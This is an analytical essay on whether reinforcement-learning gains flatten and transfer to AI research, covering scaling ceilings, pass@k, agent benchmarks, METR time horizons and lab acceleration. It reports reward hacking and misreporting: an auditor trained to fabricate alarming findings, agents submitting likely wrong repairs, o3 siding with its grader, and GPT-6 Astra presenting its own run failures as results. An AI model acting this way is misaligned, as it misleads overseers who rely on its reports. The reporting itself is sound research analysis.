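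The team's standard run had a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 2,542 chip-hours and a steepness of 1.92. If the pass rate started at 35%, it would have barely moved at a tenth of the midpoint, then reached 48% at the midpoint and nearly 61% at ten times the midpoint. Each of those two tenfold increases in compute adds almost 13 percentage points, but the next adds only 0.3. On a curve like this, shrinking gains from each tenfold increase and the approach to a ceiling are the same thing. A researcher who had measured only the first three points would have seen a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale.

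Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and its predictions closely matched the model's performance up to 100,000. The fitted curve put the ceiling on the pass rate at 64.5%. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, wrongly predicted from the same data that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%.

Runs that cover a shorter range of compute make it much harder to tell whether a ceiling exists. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. The team then nearly doubled the compute. Scores stayed closer to the straight line when the model had trained only on mathematics, but levelled off on average, as the S-curve predicted, when the training also included coding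 problems. The straight lines that OpenAI and Microsoft AI published are therefore compatible with either a ceiling just beyond the last data point or no ceiling nearby.

### What raises the ceiling

Each fitted ceiling belongs to one model, one set of training tasks and one training method. Khatri and colleagues raised it in several ways.

| Change to the training | Ceiling before and after | Midpoint before and after (chip-hours) |
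|---|---|---|
| Longer attempts, from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.610 to 0.645 | 2,542 to 11,272 |
| Larger batches, from 512 to 2,048 | 0.605 to 0.645 | 2,818 to 10,909 |
| Larger model, from 8 billion parameters to Llama 4 Scout | 0.610 to 0.710 | 2,542 to 4,242 |
| Coding problems added (mathematics score) | 0.610 to 0.595 | 2,542 to 2,896 |

Repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in each ceiling, so the last row shows no clear change. A different formula for turning scores into parameter updates also made the ceiling much higher. Other choices mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. These included how the team averaged over attempts and rescaled their scores, and whether it dropped problems the model had already mastered.

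Small experiments can mislead by making long attempts look worse than short ones. Both models start with a pass rate of 35%. On the fitted curves, the model trained with long attempts reaches 39% after 4,000 chip-hours, while the one trained with short attempts reaches 53%. After 100,000 chip-hours, the model with long attempts leads by 64% to 61%. Ord had suggested that lengthening attempts makes RL's returns look poor. Here, longer attempts more than quadruple the compute needed for half the gain, but they also bring the model to a pass rate that short attempts never reach.

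Some ceilings come from faults in the training, so a plateau in one run is weak evidence of a limit to RL. Khatri and colleagues used one program to generate attempts and another to update the model, and small rounding differences between the programs held the ceiling at 0.52. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it to 0.61. This fix made little difference once they combined all their best choices, which suggests it had been compensating for weaknesses elsewhere in the method. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), coding scores dropped sharply when researchers simply extended a run, and in other cases progress stalled. They restored progress by resetting the optimiser and the copy of the model that training uses as a reference point.

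Developers can also reach nearly the same performance with less compute. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the most important part of RL's change to a model's parameters grows linearly during training. By extrapolating from an early stretch of a run, they made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. A 2.5-fold saving is equivalent to about 0.4 orders of magnitude more compute, which helps, but a developer can gain it only once.

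The starting model matters at least as much as the RL method. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models of 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and found that RL gained more when a model had first been trained on more mathematical text. Without that training, RL could leave a model worse on some measures than supervised training alone. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the same idea to chess, where researchers can pretrain a model on human games, check every move exactly, and vary the compute for pretraining and RL together.

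These results support Beren Millidge's view that developers escape saturation by starting again from a better base model. They also fit the AI Futures Model fairly well, because a better method or base model counts as progress in software or training compute in that model. But they don't guarantee that developers will keep finding such improvements on schedule.

### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. To separate the two, they let a model try each problem many times. A measure called pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt at a problem is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

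1 − (1 − p)^k.

If RL teaches something new, the trained model should solve problems that its base model cannot solve even with a great many attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared starting models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version within 128 attempts. In a training run by the team, success on the first attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

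A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning. The base model had solved 25 very hard questions from a set of school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer had valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in coding, where a lucky guess almost never passes a whole test suite. They concluded that RL had made good answers more frequent without adding new ones, but left open whether much longer training would change the result.

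A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that RL did give a model new abilities. According to Khatri and colleagues, the experiment, called ProRL, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 chip-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can produce new abilities when it follows a curriculum.

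Longer training does not always let a model solve a wider range of problems, though. Qi and colleagues trained a small model repeatedly on the same 100,000 problems. Its accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 16 passes, and its success within 16 attempts began to fall after four. RL still raised success within 16 attempts from 34.5% to 45.1% in one of their models.

The October 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues produced both results in the same models. Usually, and especially in mathematics, RL raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered it within 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task, training the Qwen model on mathematics raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. Success within many attempts tended to increase where the base model had rarely succeeded.

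Under the pass@k formula, this can happen without any new strategy. A model that solves a problem on average once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. If RL makes success ten times as frequent, that chance rises to 64%. If RL instead cuts another problem's success rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the chance falls from near certainty to 10%. Favouring some strategies over others can therefore widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves.

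Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in the models' written reasoning on 240 questions. After RL, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This suggests a new ability but is far from proving it, because if the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of its 16 answers will include it.

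The difference between a new ability and a more reliable one matters less for automating research than it might seem. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.6% of such tasks. At 99.5% it finishes 61%. RL could therefore make a useless agent useful just by making its existing skills more reliable. So even if Yue and colleagues are right, gains from RL could go a long way toward automating coding.

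Their result matters more for research ideas that the base model would never produce. In their experiments, imitating a stronger model did expand the range of problems a small model could solve, but a frontier laboratory has no stronger model to copy. It can use human demonstrations instead, as Mechanize proposes. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which developers first collect more worked solutions to problems that a model cannot yet solve.

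### Practice on one subject, tests on another

Ord suspected that RL improves the skills it trains but does little for others. The experiments partly support this. When Qi and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with RL on mathematics, its mathematics score rose from 12.8% to 17.5%. Its average on untrained tests of code reasoning, logic, tables and common sense rose almost as much, from 23.8% to 28.2%. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.8 points in mathematics but only 1.7 on the other tests. Some of the improvement on untrained tests may have come from better habits in answering questions of any kind.

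With larger models, transfer depended on which model was trained. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse. Training to imitate worked solutions was riskier still, and made Gemma worse on every test outside mathematics.

The same team came close to running an experiment that Mechanize's founders had not run, in which the range of training tasks widens but compute stays the same. They added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 in mathematics and kept the number of training steps and attempts the same. The Qwen model improved at coding but not in all areas. Mechanize would expect this result, since two subjects offer far less variety than thousands of different environments. Nobody has yet shown publicly that training on thousands of varied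 environments produces general skill. If each new subject mainly improves performance on itself, developers will have to build environments for research taste, because they cannot count on coding tasks to teach it.

Rising scores during RL training do not guarantee improvement on other tasks. In small-batch runs, Khatri and colleagues found that scores on other tests stopped improving while scores on problems held out from the training dataset kept rising. Larger batches avoided this. An outsider who saw only one of the two sets of scores could misjudge whether RL was still improving the model.

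### Software agents

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) applied agentic RL to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. At first the model solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified, and it often failed because it wrote its commands in the wrong format. The team had the model attempt each training task ten times and trained it to imitate its 6,548 successful attempts, which raised the score to 20%. RL then raised it to 39%.

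Progress began to level off in the first of two RL stages, so the team doubled the length of text the model could handle and the number of steps it could take, and switched to harder problems. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified then rose from 35.7% to 39%.

Golubev and colleagues also tested the agent on tasks from May and June that were not in its training set.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, May | New tasks, June |
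|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After imitating its own successes | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first RL stage | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second RL stage | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The agent's score on the new tasks more than doubled, so it had clearly learned something it could use on unfamiliar problems. But the second stage brought no measurable gain on those tasks. The May score fell by 1.5 points and the June score rose by 0.5, both within the margin of error. Testing only on SWE-bench Verified would have made the second stage look more useful than the new tasks suggest.

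The new tasks are also very similar to the training tasks. They come from the same collection of faults in public Python projects, and a test suite grades them in the same way. Good scores make it unlikely that the agent had merely memorised solutions, but they are not evidence that it could design a system, work out what a vague request means or choose an experiment.

The team's choice of training tasks made this gap wider. It started with 21,336 tasks and kept 7,249, about a third. The tasks it removed included those with unclear descriptions, large code changes, or tests that gave different results when repeated. Removing them was sensible, because training with a bad grader produces bad habits, but engineers face many such tasks in their real work. Golubev and colleagues acknowledge that the reward also encouraged the agent to submit repairs that were probably wrong. An automated researcher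 with that habit would report results it had not established.

### Harder things to grade

That habit appeared in an experiment much closer to research. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. They first rewarded it for finding worrying conduct, or for correctly identifying a behaviour they had planted. It learned to manufacture alarming findings and state conclusions without evidence.

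They then had a judge model compare two investigations of the same target, and made half the training targets harmless so the auditor would not raise false alarms. After this training, Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the more powerful Opus 4.6. The skill carried over to harder targets and to different software.

This is encouraging for the part of *AI 2027* in which a company trains research taste by rewarding AI systems for impressive progress. RL improved an investigation that no test suite could grade, and the improvement carried over to a different setting. However, rewarding impressive progress is much like rewarding alarming findings, which Rosu and Wang's auditor faked. Rosu and Wang could also build a better reward because they had planted the hidden behaviour and knew what there was to find, whereas in new research nobody knows the answer in advance.

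More varied training might not remove the problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during RL, which predicts that, at fixed compute, more variety favours strategies that work across many environments. Mechanize hopes the model will learn careful problem-solving, which is one such strategy, but working out what the grader rewards is another. A model that learned to do that instead could score well in every new environment and still be a poor researcher wherever no grader exists.

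### From small open models to the frontier

The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's RL training of R1-Zero, the early version of its R1 model, though on newer chips. DeepSeek's RL run took less than 4% of the compute it used for pretraining. Leading developers have since moved towards using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, while training larger models on far more kinds of task. The specific ceilings and midpoints from these experiments therefore can't be used to predict when a frontier model's gains will level off.

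Small models can also fail to show an effect that occurs in large ones. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of o3 from later in its RL training sided more often with what they believed their grader wanted. The blogger vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed.

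The experiments are more useful for checking the forecasters' assumptions about how RL works. The AI Futures Project assumes that better methods can keep adding to capability. Khatri and colleagues obtained higher ceilings, which is good evidence that such methods exist. In the project's model, coding skill and research taste also rise together as effective compute grows. The transfer experiments count against that assumption, because training that improved one skill often left others unchanged or made them worse.

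The experiments support Mechanize's diagnosis, since practice on narrow tasks mostly improved performance on similar tasks, and repeating the same problems stopped helping. Mechanize's remedy remains untested at the scale it proposes. Ord's suspicion that RL adds little breadth looks too strong for the smallest models and for the auditors, but about right for much of what Cheng and colleagues measured. None of the experiments is relevant to Josh You's forecast, which concerns how fast developers can add compute.

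The results are also more favourable to AC than to SAR. Coding has plentiful tasks and reliable tests, and agents trained on some software repairs get better at similar ones. A developer could reach AC by training agents on more and more kinds of software work, even if skills hardly transferred between them. SAR also requires research taste. To train that, developers would need either graders that models cannot exploit or much broader transfer than these experiments found.

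## Task tests: whether skill at checkable work carries over to research

The leading models of 2026 have had much more RL, on a wider range of work, than the models in those experiments, so tests of them are better evidence about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to research.

RL is easiest where a program can check the answer, as with the library's thirty tests. Researchers also have to decide what to try, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and judge what its results mean, and no program can reliably grade those decisions. If RL on checkable work makes models better at them anyway, automated research could come soon after automated coding. Otherwise, the gains from RL have more time to flatten before research is automated. Epoch AI noted that the measures on which it had found faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on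 other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### From human hours to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. The tasks come with precise instructions and automatic scoring, and METR's staff also look for attempts that cheated the scorer. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

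p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the agent's chance of completing the task, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b). If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under seven hours.

A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model also doesn't have an even chance at every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it always completed about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people whose times were used to measure task length were new to each task, so METR compares them to new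 hires or freelancers rather than to engineers who already know a project.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of 20 November, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had predicted that the slowdown Kokotajlo also expected would come in 2026 or 2027, but the November figures don't show it yet.

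The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. By March, few of METR's earlier tasks were still hard enough to measure the best models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported that month in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the tasks took people longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. METR (2026) also corrected an error in its analysis, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The November tasks extend the range, but most of their human completion times are estimates, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

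*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, tested how much these weaknesses matter by allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for people who had failed at the tasks. These adjustments could change the horizons by more than a factor of two, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The analysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the growth rate could be wrong too.

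*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have exaggerated earlier progress, but it can't explain the growth in horizons since March 2025, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by then.

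### Tasks that a model can check for itself

Ryan Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (March 2026) that horizons were around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. He had expected them to be four times longer. He put the 50% horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years, and the 90% horizon much lower, if the model could spend about as much as a person would cost.

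Part of his evidence came from two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, then let the models run almost unaided. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor and he sometimes had to prompt the models to keep going.

Greenblatt's explanation is that a model can write tests for its own program and fix whatever fails. Even if it makes many bad decisions, the tests expose most of them, and it can keep correcting its work until the budget runs out. He thinks that beyond some point this makes the horizon grow superexponentially, and that models have reached that point on these tasks. This supports the AI Futures Project's assumption, but only for one favourable kind of work.

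Easy checking also helps developers, because they can use the same tests as a reward in RL. Greenblatt suspects that this matters less than a model's ability to check its own work. He sees a large gap in performance between tasks a model can check and tasks only its developer can check, but a much smaller gap between tasks only the developer can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, much of the twentyfold gap comes from how models correct themselves as they work, so not all of it reflects a limit on what RL can teach.

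Cotra suggests another reason why long software projects may be easier than they look. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging among themselves, but a team can divide a months-long project into parts. If the division were perfect, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project might take two months. She also names a possible exception, a mathematician who works on a hard conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough. An open research problem may be more like that conjecture than like a large software project.

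### How much of AI research is checkable

Greenblatt thinks fairly little AI research fits his description, because most experiments take a lot of resources to check or need judgement to design and interpret. The parts that fit include building well-specified internal tools and writing faster code for a precisely described experiment. He is unsure whether building RL environments fits, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is good. It is therefore unclear how quickly AI could end the shortage that Mechanize described.

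Making a training program run faster is one of the more checkable parts of AI research, and newer models help a great deal with it. In a small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model and randomly assigned them to work with Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task had a single number to improve, so the result reveals little about how much these models help people choose a research question.

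Greenblatt gave models a harder research task, improving something that people had already optimised well. The models made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to just over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. In Greenblatt's own field, safety research, the models' weak judgement had become the main obstacle to automating small projects.

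He also thought judgement was improving much more slowly than models' general ability as agents. He tentatively suggested that judgement comes mainly from pretraining, or from RL in the same field, and does not yet carry over well between fields. At the rate he saw in March, AI was at least several years from matching the best researchers at getting results from expensive experiments. That is hard to reconcile with SAR in 2027, although he allowed that faster progress in pretraining could quickly remove the obstacle. He added that AI might greatly speed up research without such good judgement, because much progress comes from fairly ordinary research that fast engineers could do.

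Greenblatt's forecasts are accordingly later than the AI Futures Project's. He gave a 30% chance of "AI R&D parity" by the end of 2028, meaning that the leading AI company would be better off dismissing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. His median for parity was early 2031, and Cotra's for a comparable milestone was early 2030. Under full automation, the dismissals would slow research by only about 5%. He gave that a 26% chance by the end of 2028, up from about 15% before the new evidence. He also forecast the AI Futures Project's AC milestone, and a reader pointed out that AC has a higher probability than parity in every year on his chart. These forecasts are all from March, when Opus 4.6 was among the best public models.

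### Measuring judgement

METR's November report also included tasks without a reliable automatic score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The models improved, though a design must be able to meet that bar without being useful to METR. METR had only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the report's authors, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

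*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured research taste more directly. It had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, then compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Random choice would give 50%, and the paper estimated that an experienced researcher would agree on 77%. With only 92 pairs, chance could move a model's score by about ten points either way, so Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from guessing.

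The test also shows how hard it would be to train taste with RL. At first, the chosen answers matched the opinions of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the team had researchers discuss their choices and discarded the ones the researchers did not feel strongly about. A developer who used quick expert opinions as a reward would therefore train a model partly on noise. Even a reliable reward would only teach the model which proposals researchers like, and they can be wrong about which will succeed.

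*TastyBench* avoids that problem by asking models to predict which papers will gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but the paper suggests that citations may be a poor measure of taste. A better test would be to give a model a research budget and see what it discovers. That would take months and a lot of compute, and luck would affect each result.

### Epoch AI's work as a test

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In February, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three of his tasks to AI agents. Epoch AI chose the tasks to cover the agents' weaknesses, including long-term planning, creativity and taste. The agents failed at all three, though Ho expected them to succeed by the end of the decade.

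A larger version followed in October. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They graded the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task to a model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They may have met the easier requirements first, so the score doesn't show that they are 65% of the way to automation.

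One of the failures shows what research judgement involves. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Its code had worked, and a program that checked only for a completed experiment and a written result might have passed it. Models could also suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

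Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and Hong (2026) again graded the work by hand in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of six models reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people. This is a serious weakness for an automated researcher, because a model that can't recognise that its work is worse has no basis for revising it.

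Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have roughly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but they differed by 17 points on this work. Models with the same general capability, as the index measures it, can therefore be quite unequal at jobs that need judgement. The AI Futures Model can't represent such a difference because it uses a single scale of capability.

The top score rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, but this is weak evidence of rapid progress. Epoch AI drops tasks that models have mastered, as it did with a basic chart that Fable 5.1 could usually make in one try, so the two averages may not cover the same tasks. Dropping mastered tasks also hides some progress, because only harder tasks remain in the average.

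### A lasting gap or a delay

These results could mean that RL on checkable tasks leaves a gap in judgement that more of the same training won't close, or that judgement is improving too, but later. The second reading explains why METR's ratings of evaluation designs rose within a year and why Epoch AI could hand over one of its tasks. The best evidence for the first is data about everyday work inside AI companies.

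OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The gap for OpenAI widened between June and October because its internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one.

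Greenblatt had estimated in March that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and saw no sign that the gap was growing quickly. Some of the disagreement probably comes from method, since Greenblatt was discussing 50% horizons and Naam 80% horizons, and Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations. Employees may also give AI messier work as they come to trust it, which would hold down the internal horizon even as the models improve. A slow rise in that horizon is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting gap than it appears.

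A gap that stays the same size as a ratio is a fixed delay in time. If horizons double every 3.6 months both on benchmarks and on real work, real work trails a 33-fold gap by

3.6 × log₂ 33 ≈ 18 months.

The more slowly the horizon on real work grows, the longer it takes to reach the level that benchmarks show today. The table shows how long that takes using Greenblatt's upper estimate of the gap and Naam's figure for OpenAI. The slower rows use Greenblatt's guess that pretraining, which he considers the source of most judgement, advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

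| Doubling time on real work | Months to close a 3-fold gap | Months to close a 33-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 6 | 18 |
| 7.2 months | 11 | 36 |
| 10.8 months | 17 | 54 |

The evidence fits the slower rows better than the first row. Models' judgement is improving, which counts against a permanent gap between it and their skill at checkable work. But Greenblatt and Naam both found that judgement, or the everyday work that depends on it, was improving more slowly.

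To settle this, researchers would need to give several generations of models the same judgement tasks, use graders who don't know which work came from AI, and compare the trend in scores with those models' time horizons. If judgement trailed time horizons by a steady delay, that would mean it was following checkable skill. If the delay kept growing, and judgement barely improved while time horizons rose another tenfold, the case for a lasting gap would be much stronger. TASTE would need many more pairs for this comparison, because it can't reliably detect a gain of five points.

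Researchers would also need to know when the gains came. Greenblatt's explanation predicts that judgement will improve mainly when developers pretrain a better base model or use RL on research itself. If judgement jumped with each new base model and hardly moved during RL on code, the delay could close for reasons other than RL. SAR would then depend more on pretraining, and a flattening of the gains from RL on checkable tasks would postpone it less.

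Which of the two readings is right matters much more for SAR than for AC. If SAR came six months after AC, the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 would remain possible. A delay of three years or more would push SAR to around 2030 even if AC arrived next year, and RL or a replacement for it would have to keep producing gains until then.

Research could still speed up greatly during such a delay. In an earlier Epoch AI study, the AI researchers interviewed said that forming hypotheses and planning were vital but took a fairly small part of a project's time, and they expected engineering to drive automation. If forming hypotheses and planning took a tenth of the time and AI made everything else instantaneous, researchers could finish projects up to ten times as fast, given enough compute for the experiments. The company would still need people for the hypotheses and planning, so it would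 not have reached SAR.

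## Observation inside laboratories: how much AI already speeds up AI research

AI can speed up research well before it can replace researchers. The best public evidence of how much it already speeds up research comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, also interviewed about fifteen employees. In conclusions published on 5 November, METR said that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI.

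### A doubling, give or take

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the estimates reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
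|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing those assumptions produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Judging by benchmarks alone, Anthropic's progress may have barely accelerated or nearly tripled in pace.

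METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress had been fairly slow for a while before late 2025, which would make the later growth look more impressive than it was.

Scores from unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more believable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, could explain the scores of the company's public models. But later internal models continued the steeper trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

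The comparison period already includes the acceleration that Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, so the new growth comes on top of the gains from the first wave of RL. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd recommends watching Anthropic's index most closely because he thinks agentic coding skills matter most for starting a feedback loop. These skills are also among those that RL trains most directly.

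METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Midway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

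Readers therefore have to trust METR more than METR would like, but there are some reasons to do so. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free tokens. Mowshowitz writes that METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration. Anthropic's own estimate was also close. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

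### How much of it comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more ideas.

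At this stage, AI was mostly helping people do research. METR reported that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen "signs of life". This fits the task tests, in which models were much better at writing code than at choosing research directions. A company can speed up its research considerably by implementing ideas faster, so the speedup is not evidence that AI has acquired research taste.

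Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This counts against an early flattening of gains from RL, because METR saw Anthropic's internal metrics for both RL and pretraining. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR didn't publish separate growth rates for the two stages. Gains from RL could already be shrinking, and AECI would still rise quickly if better pretraining made up the difference.

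Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI plausibly be the cause. In a filing for its stock-market launch, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold too.

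### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold labour uplift

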